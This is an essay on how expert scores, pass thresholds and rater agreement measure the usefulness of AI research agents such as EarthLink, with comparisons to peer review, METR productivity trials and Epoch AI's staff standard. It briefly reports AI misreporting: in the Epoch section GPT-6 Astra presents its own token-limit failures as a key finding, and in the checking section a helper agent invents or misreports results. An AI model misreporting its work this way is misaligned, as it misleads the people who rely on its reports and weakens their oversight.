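Experts can disagree because they apply different standards, and all these remedies would wrongly treat that disagreement as an error to reduce. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026), three experts rated an AI system's mental-health responses, and the single-rater ICC was 0.27. They disagreed most on the highest-stakes items, such as whether the system kept proper boundaries. On some items, when one expert scored a response high, the others tended to score it low. The experts had different clinical frameworks and different views of what such a system should do.

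If one expert gives a 5 and another gives a 1 because they disagree on principle, the average of 3 is neither expert's opinion. Adding raters wouldn't help, because the average would only become a more precise measure of how many people from each school of thought the organisers had recruited.

Raters of research agents can also disagree because experts in the field do. Climate scientists differ over how far to trust emergent constraints, the statistical relationships in EarthLink's task on African temperatures. If one rater marks down every plan that uses them and another never does, the disagreement is useful because it shows that the method is in dispute, which the agent should have noted in its report. But if one rater marks down an El Niño plan because it leaves the warming trend in the data and another gives it a 5, the second rater has probably missed the problem.

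Organisers need a short written reason for each score to tell whether raters disagree because of an oversight or a difference of principle. A reason that can be checked against the data suggests an oversight. If a rater gives the same reason repeatedly, and colleagues understand it but reject it, that suggests a difference of principle, and reporting a separate average for each camp is then more honest than reporting a single one.

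### How this compares with peer review

Scientists disagree a good deal when they judge each other's work. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies of how well journal reviewers agree, covering 19,443 manuscripts. Average agreement was 0.34 on the ICC or a similar measure, and 0.17 on kappa.

Committees agree with each other little better than individual raters do. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent 166 submissions to two separate committees, which reached different decisions on about a quarter of them. If each committee had accepted a random quarter of the papers, they would have differed on 37.5 percent. Kappa was therefore only about 0.3, even though each decision drew on several reviews.

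ProCARE's single-rater values for design, figures and reports are 0.40 to 0.51, somewhat higher than the 0.34 for journal reviewers. The panel formula gives 0.72 for five journal reviewers and 0.77 to 0.84 for ProCARE's five raters. This advantage is modest considering that ProCARE's raters shared a rubric and a single dataset, while journal editors often deliberately choose reviewers with different expertise. The diabetes and mental-health panels had a single-rater value of 0.27, which is lower than that of the journal reviewers.

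## Setting the score that counts as useful

Even if raters agree perfectly, their scores can't support a claim such as "this agent does useful work on 44 percent of tasks" until someone chooses a threshold and decides what reaching it means. EarthLink's developers chose 4 out of 5, but they describe that score in two inconsistent ways.

### One score, two descriptions

In their results section, Guo and colleagues call an output useful in practice if it scores 4 or higher, and they compare such outputs to a junior researcher's work. In their methods section, they sort the composite scores into bands with different names.

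| Composite score | Results section | Methods section |
|---|---|---|
| Above 4 | Useful, like a junior researcher's work | "Expert-level" |
| Exactly 4 | Useful, like a junior researcher's work | "Research-ready with minor oversight" |
| 2.5 to just under 4 | Below the threshold | "Research-ready with minor oversight" |
| 2 to just under 2.5 | Below the threshold | No name |
| Below 2 | Below the threshold | Needs significant expert intervention |

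A task that scores 4.2 therefore counts as both a junior researcher's work and an expert's. Several tasks could also easily score exactly 4. If three raters give whole-number scores out of 5 on three dimensions, a total of 36 out of 45 points averages 4.00, while the nearest totals, 35 and 37, average 3.89 and 4.11.

The choice of band greatly changes the headline result. Suppose 13 of the 36 tasks scored above 4, three scored exactly 4, 15 fell between 2.5 and 4, two fell in the unnamed gap and three scored below 2. These counts are invented, except that the first two add up to EarthLink's 16 passes.

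| Headline | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| "Expert-level" | 13 | 36% |
| Useful in practice | 16 | 44% |
| "Research-ready with minor oversight" or better | 31 | 86% |

Guo and colleagues give only the count of 16 in their text. At most 16 tasks were expert-level, and anywhere from 16 to 36 could have been research-ready or better.

The middle band's name, "research-ready with minor oversight", is hard to defend. A task that scores 3 for the plan, 2 for the code and 3 for the figures averages 2.67, which puts it in this band. But by the rubric's description, code that scores 2 gives results that can't support any further analysis, so someone would have to do more than minor oversight and rewrite it.

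A team that sees the scores before it picks a threshold can choose one that makes the results look better. Guo and colleagues say they fixed the rubric in advance, but they don't say whether they also fixed the threshold.

### How an average can hide a failure

Guo and colleagues don't say how they combined the scores for plan, code and figures into a composite, but they probably took a plain average. The table applies an average and two stricter rules to four invented outputs.

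| Output | Plan | Code | Figures | Average | Average at least 4 | Every score at least 4 | Average at least 4, nothing below 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2 | 5 | 4.00 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| B | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4.33 | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.00 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| D | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.67 | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Outputs A and C have the same average, but a scientist can use only C. A's code gives wrong or inadequate results, though its figures may present them beautifully. Output B has the highest average of the four, although its figures contain an obvious error, such as a wrong unit on an axis.

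A plain average is a compensatory rule, meaning that a high score on one dimension can offset a low score on another. A conjunctive rule requires every dimension to pass. Three whole-number scores from 1 to 5 can combine in 125 ways. Of these, 20 average at least 4, but only eight of those 20 have every score at 4 or higher.

Letting a high score on one part offset a low score on another makes sense when the user can easily supply what is missing. A scientist who gets correct results and ugly figures can redraw the figures in an hour. It makes much less sense when the low score is for code, because a good plan doesn't correct a wrong calculation.

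Under the conjunctive rule, each added condition gives an output another chance to fail because of rater error. Suppose a very large panel would score an output 4.3 on all three dimensions, but only three raters score it, and individual scores on each dimension have a standard deviation of 0.8. If the raters' errors on the three dimensions are unrelated, the average across dimensions reaches 4 about 87 percent of the time, but all three dimension scores reach 4 only about 41 percent of the time. If each rater is equally harsh or lenient on every dimension, the output passes about 74 percent of the time under either rule.

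One compromise for EarthLink would be to require a code score of at least 4, the lowest at which the final results are correct, and let the plan and figure scores offset each other as long as neither falls below 3. Output A would then fail and B would pass. Passing B is fine if a scientist will check the figure before using it, but not if the figure goes straight into a report.

In an Upwork study of 322 real freelance jobs, described in People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can’t Finish Without You*, expert freelancers wrote 5 to 20 criteria for each job and labeled each one critical, important, optional or pitfall. A job counted as complete only if the AI model's work met every critical and important criterion.

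Passing a job only if it meets every required criterion prevents good formatting from making up for a missing result, but it also lowers a model's pass rate when the expert lists more required criteria. A model that meets each criterion 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, would pass 59 percent of jobs with five required criteria and 12 percent of jobs with 20.

Other evaluations set the pass mark as a percentage of the rubric. DAYJOB: Tax, a set of 50 professional tax assignments listed in Surge AI's *HANDBOOK.md Agents*, requires 95 percent. The strongest model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passes 10.8 percent of attempts. On a rubric with 20 equally weighted items, an attempt could miss one item and still pass, whether the error was a clumsy heading or the wrong amount of tax.

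OpenAI's FrontierScience, a benchmark from December 2025, has a lower pass mark. Its research questions come with ten-point rubrics, and an answer counts as correct if it earns at least 7 points. The rule is compensatory, so an answer can pass despite losing up to three points for mistakes or omissions. GPT-5.2 had the highest success rate at launch, at 25 percent. A pass mark of 6 or 8 could have given quite a different rate for the same answers.

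### A joint rule for consulting reports

*Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*, from May 2026, combines both kinds of rule. Three agents worked on 70 management-consulting tasks, many of which contained deliberate traps, such as a footnote that contradicts the main text. Experts ran an average of 15 pass/fail checks on each response, then scored it from 0 to 3 on data integrity, analytical rigour, relevance, execution and format. A response was acceptable if it passed at least 80 percent of its checks, averaged at least 2.5 on the five criteria and did not score 0 on any of them.

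OpenAI's o3-deep-research met this standard on 15.7 percent of the tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each met it on 12.9 percent. In total, 29 of the 210 responses were acceptable. The paper gives enough detail to work out how other rules would have changed the result.

| Rule | Responses that pass | Share of 210 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 80% of checks | 59 | 28% |
| The same, and every criterion at least 2 | 42 | 20% |
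| The same checks, and an average of at least 2.5 (the actual rule) | 29 | 14% |

All three rules are reasonable, but the loosest gives twice the pass rate of the strictest. Thirty responses passed the checks but fell short on the expert scores. Twelve of these scored below 2 on only one criterion: execution in five cases, data integrity in four and format in three.

The ban on zeros never changed an outcome. The paper keeps it as a safeguard for future data, but it can't have any effect while the average has to reach 2.5, because a 0 and four 3s average only 2.4. A ban on 1s could matter, since a 1 and four 3s average 2.6 and would pass, but no accepted response had a 1.

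The exact wording of a cut-off can also matter. The paper's summary requires more than 80 percent of the checks, while its formula requires at least 80 percent. On a task with 15 checks, a response that passes 12 scores exactly 80 percent, so it fails under the first wording and passes under the second. The rule also sets a cut-off for the average of five whole-number scores. That average moves in steps of 0.2, so both wordings require 2.6 or more.

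A pass rate also doesn't show how bad the failed responses are. The paper combines checks and expert scores into a score out of 100, which drops to zero if any criterion is 0. On this score, o3 averaged 61.4 and Claude 38.5, although their acceptance rates were nearly the same. Claude had a zero on at least one criterion in 29 of its 70 responses, compared with seven for o3. Without the penalty for zeros, o3 averaged 61.5 and Claude 50.2. Someone planning to repair the outputs would therefore much rather start with o3's.

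### How certain is 16 out of 36?

EarthLink passed 16 of its 36 tasks, or 44 percent. If those tasks were a random sample of all such climate analyses, the 95 percent interval for the pass rate would run from about 30 to 60 percent. By chance, an agent that passes a third of such tasks in the long run, or one that passes more than half, could also have passed 16.

Many of the 36 tasks repeat a question with a different variable, and the list has only 17 different task descriptions. If the tasks carry only as much information as 17 unrelated ones, the interval widens to about 24 to 67 percent. The developers also chose the tasks rather than sampling them at random, and no interval of this kind accounts for the chance that they picked tasks that suit their agent.

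Rater error adds to the uncertainty. Suppose again that the spread between experts is 0.8, so the average of three raters has a standard error of 0.46. The table shows how often an output would then pass.

| Score from a very large panel | Chance that three raters average at least 4 |
|---|---|
| 3.2 | 4% |
| 3.5 | 14% |
| 3.8 | 33% |
| 4.0 | 50% |
| 4.2 | 67% |
| 4.6 | 90% |

Suppose a very large panel would score four of the 36 tasks at 4.6, twelve at 4.2, twelve at 3.8 and eight at 3.2. Sixteen tasks should then pass. A panel of three raters would also pass about 16 on average, but it would wrongly pass about four tasks and wrongly fail about four others. The total would be roughly right, but a scientist who used the list of passes to decide which analyses to hand over to the agent would often choose wrongly.

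The errors cancel in this example because the tasks lie fairly evenly on both sides of 4. If all 36 tasks deserved a score of 3.8, three raters would still pass about 12 of them.

The spread of 0.8 is an assumption, and EarthLink's raters may well be more consistent than that. If the error were about 0.31 points, as the scores for ProCARE's figures imply, an output that deserves 3.8 would pass 26 percent of the time.

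Extra raters help most on tasks that score close to the pass mark of 4. Organisers could have three experts score every task, then send those between 3.5 and 4.5 to three more. They need to recheck narrow passes as well as narrow failures, because rechecking only the failures would turn some of them into passes without removing any lucky passes, which would inflate the number of passes. Publishing every task's score would also help, because readers could see how many passes depend on a tenth of a point.

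### Giving a cut-off a meaning

More raters would make each task's score more accurate, but they wouldn't show that 4 is the right cutoff. Examiners in education have the same problem when they decide how many correct answers should earn a licence or a diploma, and they have developed methods for it.

In the Angoff method, judges imagine a candidate who is only just good enough to pass. They estimate the chance that this candidate would get each item right, and the sum of those chances is the pass mark. In the example below, three invented judges apply the method to the five yes/no items for figures from the discussion of rubrics. Their imagined candidate is a junior researcher whose work is barely acceptable.

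| Item | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text matches the figures | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| Axis labels and units are correct | 95% | 90% | 85% |
| Range and colour scale suit the data | 60% | 70% | 50% |
| Legend or colour bar is present | 90% | 85% | 80% |
| Figures support the conclusion | 70% | 60% | 65% |
| **Expected items met** | **4.05** | **3.85** | **3.70** |

The average is 3.87, so a set of figures would have to satisfy four of the five items to pass. For an anchored scale like EarthLink's, the judges would instead estimate what a barely acceptable output would score on each dimension.

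The method requires judges to define "good enough" before anyone sees a result. But it sets only how many items an output must meet, not which ones, so a chart that is unreadable because it lacks a colour bar could still pass. Judges also find it hard to picture a borderline candidate, and an agent may not resemble one. An agent can format its output flawlessly and still get a number wrong, whereas a weak junior researcher tends to make small mistakes throughout.

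In the contrasting-groups method, one group of experts sorts real outputs into usable and unusable without a rubric, while other raters score the same outputs as usual. The organisers then look for the score that best separates the usable outputs from the unusable ones.

In an invented example, ten usable outputs score 3.4, 3.7, 3.8, 3.9, 4.1, 4.2, 4.4, 4.5, 4.6 and 4.8. Ten unusable ones score 2.1, 2.6, 2.9, 3.1, 3.2, 3.3, 3.5, 3.6, 3.9 and 4.2. No cut-off separates the two groups perfectly.

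| Cut-off | Usable outputs that fail | Unusable outputs that pass | Total errors | Cost if a wrong pass counts three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 13 |
| 3.7 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| 4.0 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| 4.3 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

A cut-off score of 3.7 produces the fewest errors, but 4.3 is better if passing a bad output does three times as much harm as failing a good one. The right cut-off therefore depends on the consequences of a mistake. A scientist who is testing an idea and will check the result anyway can accept a lower cut-off than an agency that wants to publish the figure.

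This method would suit EarthLink because the team already has scored outputs and would need only the second judgement. The experts who sort the outputs mustn't see the scores, which could sway them and make the two judgements agree. The team would also have to test the cut-off on new outputs, since a cut-off fitted to 20 examples will look more accurate on those 20 than it is on others.

The simplest approach is to ask raters whether they would use the output in their own work as it is, after a short correction, or not at all. Their answers give a pass rate without a cut-off on the five-point scale. They can also be used to check a cut-off: 4 is too strict if most raters would use outputs that score 3.6, and too lenient if they would reject many that score 4.2. But the question is hypothetical, and raters may say yes more readily when their names won't be on the result.

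### Human work as the threshold

Guo and colleagues compare a score of 4 to a junior researcher's work. The direct way to test that is to have junior researchers do some of the 36 tasks and mix their outputs in with the agent's for scoring. Suppose ten of the junior researchers' outputs scored 3.1, 3.4, 3.6, 3.7, 3.9, 4.0, 4.1, 4.3, 4.4 and 4.7. The median of 3.95 would support a threshold of 4 as the level of typical junior work.

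But half of the junior researchers' outputs would then fail, and EarthLink's 44 percent would be nearly as good as their 50 percent. For most junior work to pass, the threshold would have to be lower. In this example it would be about 3.6, which eight of the ten outputs reach.

Some evaluations compare outputs with human work instead of using a rating scale. The Remote Labor Index is a set of freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Evaluators compare the AI's work on each project with a version that a paid professional produced. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* defines the automation rate as the share of projects on which evaluators judge the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. Scale Labs, which developed the index with the centre, puts the average project at 28.9 hours of work and $632.60,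 and the medians at 11.5 hours and $200.

GDPval, a 2025 benchmark from OpenAI, makes a similar comparison for office work. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues built its tasks from the work of professionals in 44 occupations, who had an average of 14 years' experience. They found that the best models of the time were approaching the experts in the quality of their work.

Comparing an agent's work directly with a professional's avoids arguments over whether 4 or 3.7 is the right cutoff, and "as good as a professional's" is easy to understand. But the standard depends on which professional the organisers hired and how hard that person tried. It can also be stricter than usefulness requires. A client may pay for a report that is slightly worse than the best one available, and a climate scientist may prefer a rough map in ten minutes to a perfect one next week.

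### Epoch AI's standard for its own staff

Epoch AI set its threshold at the quality it expects from its employees. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the first round, from October. Six models received 11 tasks from Epoch AI's work in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model got about the same background information as a new employee, its own workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

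The graders used the criteria an employee's work would have to meet. A score of 100 percent means that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score, 65 percent. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) call this "still a failed task" and say that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of these outputs if a person had submitted it.

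They also warn against treating 65 percent as two thirds of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier criteria and missed the hard ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes, so 22 percent of the runs couldn't return an answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A report like that could meet most rubric items, from a clear question to tidy charts, and still reach a false conclusion.

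In Hong's second round, published on 17 November 2026, none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. In the research tasks, they reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so a model would be a poor choice for setting the threshold.

Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor on one task, the analysis of a data centre. They would have passed if contractors had been the standard, but they failed because the standard was another kind of worker. "Junior researcher" is an equally loose standard, since it could mean a first-year doctoral student or a postdoc with ten papers.

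Epoch's rule suits its question of whether a model can take over a task without supervision. It would be too strict for EarthLink, which its developers present as a copilot for scientists who check the work. Hong and colleagues accept that an output below 100 percent can still help if someone finds and fixes the mistakes. Employees' first drafts may need changes too. Grading a few of these drafts, mixed in with the models' work, would show how often people reach 100 percent on the first attempt.

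The lack of passes also depends partly on how Epoch chose the tasks. Before the October results, the team removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If the task had stayed in, that round would probably have included at least one pass. If a team keeps removing tasks that models have learned to do, the remaining set will always make them look incapable, however much of the work they have taken over. Reporting the number of removed tasks next to the pass rate would correct that impression.

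## What the scores say about usefulness to a scientist

A laboratory considering an agent like EarthLink wants to know whether using it would lead to more or better science. An expert score measures only how good one output was by one rubric. Inferring from that score that the agent helps scientists takes four further steps, each with its own assumption.

| Step | Assumption | How it could fail |
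|---|---|---|
| Good scores on the test tasks mean good work on a scientist's own tasks | The tasks resemble real work | The scientist's own question is much vaguer than the test requests |
| A scientist would use work of this quality | The rater would act on the output | The rater gives a map a 4 but would redraw it before publishing it |
| Using the output saves time | Checking costs less than doing | Tracing an error through someone else's script takes all day |
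| The saving lasts | Someone finds the errors before they spread | A wrong average ends up in a paper, and other groups build on it |

### A time account

Suppose an analysis would take a climate scientist ten hours. Writing the request and checking the agent's output takes two hours, and 44 percent of the outputs are useful. The scientist redoes the others from scratch. In 5 percent of all tasks, the scientist accepts a wrong output and finds out later. Fixing the work that depended on it takes another 20 hours, on top of redoing the analysis. The 44 percent comes from EarthLink, and the other numbers are invented.

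hours saved per task = (share useful × hours to do) − hours to check − (share with a missed error × extra hours lost)

This gives 4.4 − 2 − 1, or 1.4 hours saved per task. The other columns change some of the numbers.

| | First case | Slower check | Costlier errors | Short task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours to do the task | 10 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Hours to check the output | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Share useful | 44% | 44% | 44% | 44% |
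| Share with a missed error | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Extra hours lost per missed error | 20 | 20 | 60 | 4 |
| **Hours saved per task** | **1.4** | **−0.6** | **−0.6** | **−0.3** |

In the first case, the agent stops saving time once checking takes more than 3.4 hours, about a third of the time the analysis would take. Even if the scientist never missed an error, checking would have to take less than 44 percent of the time needed to do the task for the agent to save time. EarthLink's pass rate is also uncertain, and across its interval of roughly 30 to 60 percent, the agent saves between zero and three hours in the first case.

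The time an agent saves also depends on how easily the scientist can spot its failures. In the second column, every check takes four hours. If the scientist could reject the obviously bad outputs in half an hour, and only the useful 44 percent and the deceptive 5 percent needed the full four hours, the average check would take 2.2 hours. The agent would then save 1.2 hours per task instead of losing 0.6. Silent errors take a full check to find, so they use up the scientist's time even when they are caught.

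A failed output may still be useful. If 30 percent of outputs fail but the scientist can repair them in half the time the task would take, that saves another 1.5 hours per task on average, enough for a net gain even with the slower check. EarthLink's pass count excludes these repairable outputs.

### What scientists ask AI to do

The first assumption is that the tasks resemble real work. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study, analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists with free access to ChatGPT. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's messages about science. EarthLink's tasks are nearly all data analysis, so even a perfect score would apply to only a minority of what these scientists asked for.

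Counting messages probably understates how much scientists use AI for analysis, though, since one message can start hours of computation while polishing a paragraph can take five. 许 (2026) also reported in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*, for *China Science Daily*, that the participants were people who wanted to use AI. To protect privacy, software sorted the messages, and nobody read them to check the categories.

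EarthLink's requests also state fairly clearly what the user wants, whereas much research starts from a question that nobody knows how to answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on two such questions. They took each question from an unpublished paper submitted to NeurIPS and asked one or two of the paper's authors to grade the agent's answer as they would a conference submission. The agent couldn't look up the findings, and the graders had spent months on the same problem. One question was about how language models' personas are structured and how far people can control them. The other called for a method to detect when new data differ from the data that a prediction model relies on.

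The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question. They reviewed the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset their papers. People fixed a bug in the agent software, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable rewrite, but did none of the engineering for the experiments. The graders gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

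Both graders found the agents' first hypotheses similar to their own early ideas. But the agents rejected those hypotheses after weak tests on small, often artificial or hand-picked datasets. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few ways to detect changed data and, when they failed, concluded that no such method would work. Raters who scored only the opening plan and the code would probably have given good marks to a project that didn't answer its question.

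Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they had their own preferred approaches. The core team discloses that some members are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is near. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way when one question was repeated with it, but stronger models have appeared since. The rejections are also little evidence about routine climate statistics, where the user has already chosen the question and often the method.

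### What scientists want to know before they rely on a result

A rater who gives an output a 4 doesn't have to put their own name on the work. In November 2026, Ai2, an AI research institute that builds scientific tools, published *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*. It describes interviews with 17 natural, applied and social scientists about what they would need before trusting agents with their own studies. Ai2 grouped their answers under validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency.

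A correct answer meets only part of this list. The scientists also wanted to know which sources an agent had left out, whether it had followed the requested method and which files it had opened. Several check AI answers against the original publications because they worry about subtle mistakes stated confidently and about tools retrieving only studies that support a favoured hypothesis.

EarthLink's rubric covers some of these concerns, since raters can see the plan and the scripts. Privacy hardly matters for public climate data, but it matters for an agent like ProCARE, which works with hospital records. Such an agent could earn a 5 for its design, code and figures and still be unusable because it had opened files it wasn't permitted to open.

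Interviews with seventeen people from Ai2's existing network can't show how common each concern is, and what scientists say they would check may differ from what they do check. The interviews are more useful for finding questions that a rubric has left out. Organisers could add a question to the rubric asking raters what else they would need to see before using the output.

### What checking costs

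In the OpenAI study, which recorded behaviour, Liao and colleagues found that scientists followed up on about a third of their requests by asking ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its output. Within the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request needed more scientific expertise. The rate was 38 percent for writing and 34 percent for research software, according to 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study.

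The share of requests that needed follow-up, a third, doesn't measure how many answers were faulty or how many the scientists checked. A scientist can ask for a revision because the first answer was promising, or confirm a number in the data file without typing anything. The survey is better evidence of the burden on scientists, since 45.4 percent of respondents named the time spent checking and correcting as a difficulty, more than named any other problem.

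The respondents nevertheless estimated that the same work would have taken 1.9 times as long without AI, and 2.83 times as long for research software. *OpenAI pilot participants estimate AI nearly halves research time* (EconoTimes, 2026) points out that no separate group did the work without AI. In a survey of over 600 scientists by Google and its partners, described in *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), respondents likewise reported saving nearly seven hours a week. OpenAI and Google both sell the tools in question, but the larger problem is that people may not know how much time they have saved.

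A randomised trial by METR showed how wrong such estimates can be. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, had 16 developers complete 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. For each task, chance decided whether they could use AI. On a task that would take ten hours without AI, the averages work out as follows:

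| | Hours with AI |
|---|---|
| What developers expected beforehand | 7.6 |
| What they believed afterwards | 8.0 |
| What the trial measured | 11.9 |

The developers were slower with AI but felt faster. The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a 95 percent interval of 2 to 39 percent, but even a 2 percent slowdown would contradict their impression.

That result applies to the AI tools of early 2025. In a February 2026 update, METR (2026) reported on a second trial, which began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI (confidence interval 38 percent less to 9 percent more), and the new recruits took 4 percent less (15 percent less to 9 percent more). Both intervals include the possibility of no effect.

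METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they held back some tasks for the same reason, so the trial lost many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most. Paying $50 an hour instead of $150 probably made this worse. Some participants also used agents in the background while doing something else, so it was hard to measure how long a task took. METR thinks developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026 than a year before, but it can't tell from its data by how much.

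Both trials studied software developers, not climate scientists, and neither measured how long it takes to check an EarthLink figure. But they show that raters' guesses about time saved can't replace measuring it. METR suggests giving people fixed tasks to do with or without AI, which would work well for EarthLink because its 36 tasks already exist. Scientists would do some tasks with the agent and some without, and other experts would score all the results without knowing which were which.

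Speeding up one stage may also speed up the whole project by a smaller factor. Kwa (2026), writing for METR, notes that Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but didn't necessarily do eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. If the code is as good as before, Kwa still estimates from models that researchers' output more than doubled, though others at METR disagree. In the Google survey, scientists reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Faster analysis had partly shifted the delay to experiments and validation.

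### When an error gets past the check

A missed error may take up colleagues' time, though the time account counts it as time lost by the scientist who missed it. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, cites data from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Individual developers kept their gains, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change grew several times faster than those gains.

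The teams may still have saved time overall despite these growth rates. If ten hours of coding fall by 15 percent and one hour of review rises by 60 percent, the team still saves 54 minutes. But the data show that part of the burden falls on reviewers, whom a survey of individual users would miss.

Peer review is supposed to catch what authors overlook, but an AI reviewer could miss an error if it tends to make the same mistakes as the agent that did the analysis. 许 reports that over a quarter of the scientists in the OpenAI study used AI to assess manuscripts, although many journals restrict or forbid this. Few authors declare their use of AI, so readers often don't know to look for an agent's mistakes.

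Checks within an agent can catch false results. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which a helper agent invented or misreported results. The main agent, which had instructions to double-check, caught all five before the final draft. EarthLink's checking agents do a similar job, but the only way to measure how many errors they miss is to plant some deliberately.

### The case for expert scores

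Expert scores give the share of an agent's outputs that are useful, which is needed to estimate how much time the agent saves. Separate scores for plans, code and figures also show developers which stage is weakest and where to start. If a trial found only that EarthLink saves 1.4 hours per task, its developers wouldn't know which stage to improve.

Experts notice faults that nobody has written a test for, and they know which faults matter most. The agents in the shadow evaluations asked AI reviewers for comments, and those comments included many of the objections that the human graders later raised. But the AI reviewers mixed serious objections, such as the hand-picked data, with many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats. The human graders made it clear that the hand-picked data undermined the whole paper.

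Scoring by experts also takes much less time than a trial. At half an hour per output, three raters need a total of 54 hours to score EarthLink's 36 tasks. A trial in which scientists did every task once with the agent and once without, at about ten hours each time, would take about 720 hours. The agent's developers might have replaced it by the time the trial ended. Raters also don't have to give up AI for half of their own work, a requirement that drove software developers away from METR's second trial.

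Organisers could make the scores more informative with almost no extra work by timing the raters and asking whether they would use each output. The times would roughly indicate how long a scientist would need to check an output, though someone who already knows the dataset might be faster and someone who has to defend the result in print might take longer.

### Equal scores, different help

EarthLink's raters scored finished outputs, but its users can discuss the plan with the agent first. *PersonaScienceBench* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested such conversations on 200 computational tasks from five existing benchmarks. A language model played the researcher, who often held information that the agent needed. This simulated researcher had one of four profiles, or none, while the tasks and grading stayed the same. For example, one profile favoured brief, direct messages, and another favoured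 detailed guidance and familiar methods. The agent could learn these preferences only through conversation.

Three of the 23 models in the study had almost the same task score but behaved quite differently. For tasks where the request left out necessary facts, the third column gives the share of those facts that the agent obtained.

| Model | Task score out of 100 | Missing facts obtained | Repetition of its own earlier wording |
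|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 32.9 | 68% | 24% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 32.6 | 71% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 32.0 | 90% | 13% |

A scientist who writes complete instructions might do equally well with any of the three, but one who forgets to mention the period or the boundary conditions would probably do better with Gemini 3 Flash. This comparison is imperfect because the same model played both the agent and the researcher. Some facts may have stayed hidden because the simulated researcher answered badly.

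An agent's usefulness can also depend on who is using it. GPT-6 Astra averaged 45.5 across the scientific fields with a simulated engineer who liked concrete explanations, and 40.0 with a researcher who had no profile. The intervals overlap, and the engineer profile had only one run per task, so the difference could be noise. The conversations differed more clearly. In failed attempts at tasks with missing facts, Astra obtained every missing fact 20 to 42 percent of the time with the four profiles, but never without a profile. All these attempts count as failures in the final score, though some would have left a scientist with a complete specification to work from.

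Real scientists may behave differently from simulated ones. To see whether EarthLink has the same problem, evaluators could ask several climate scientists to request the same analysis in their own words, let each correct the plan, and have other experts score the results.

### Repeated runs

Two very different agents can each pass 16 of 36 tasks when each task is run once. The first passes the same 16 tasks every time and always fails the other 20. The second has a 44 percent chance of passing any task on any attempt. The table shows the total time saved over the 36 tasks, assuming that a task takes ten hours to do, no errors are missed, and users of the first agent have learned which 16 tasks to give it.

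| Hours to check each output | Always passes the same 16 | Passes any task 44% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 128 hours saved | 88 hours saved |
| 5 | 80 hours saved | 20 hours lost |

A predictable agent is more useful because scientists stop checking outputs that were never going to help them. Running each task three to five times would show whether EarthLink is predictable. Raters wouldn't have to score every run in full, since a program could first compare the numbers across runs and pick out the tasks where they differ.

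### Choosing questions and keeping skills

EarthLink's scores don't cover the choice of research question, which seems to be a weakness of other agents. The SnyderBench results suggested this for political science. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a coding agent received one or two sentences about a research area, chose its own questions, researched them and wrote five papers. AI reviewers rated the papers as favourable or borderline for a workshop but below the standard of a main conference, and gave them low marks for novelty. Nobody had compared those reviewers' judgements with human decisions.

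Agents can also influence which questions people choose. Of the scientists in the OpenAI study, 68 percent had used ChatGPT to explore or refine research ideas. In about 23 percent of the messages about ideas, they asked it to propose the question. Scientists in the Google survey reported a shift towards safer questions. Scoring outputs one at a time would not detect such a shift. If a team picks routine comparisons because EarthLink handles them well, every output could score 5 while the team's research becomes less interesting.

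The effect on scientists' own skills takes even longer to appear. An early-career biologist told Ai2 that they limited their use of AI while learning skills they hoped to teach future students. Another researcher doubted that a correct result was enough if the person who produced it learned nothing.

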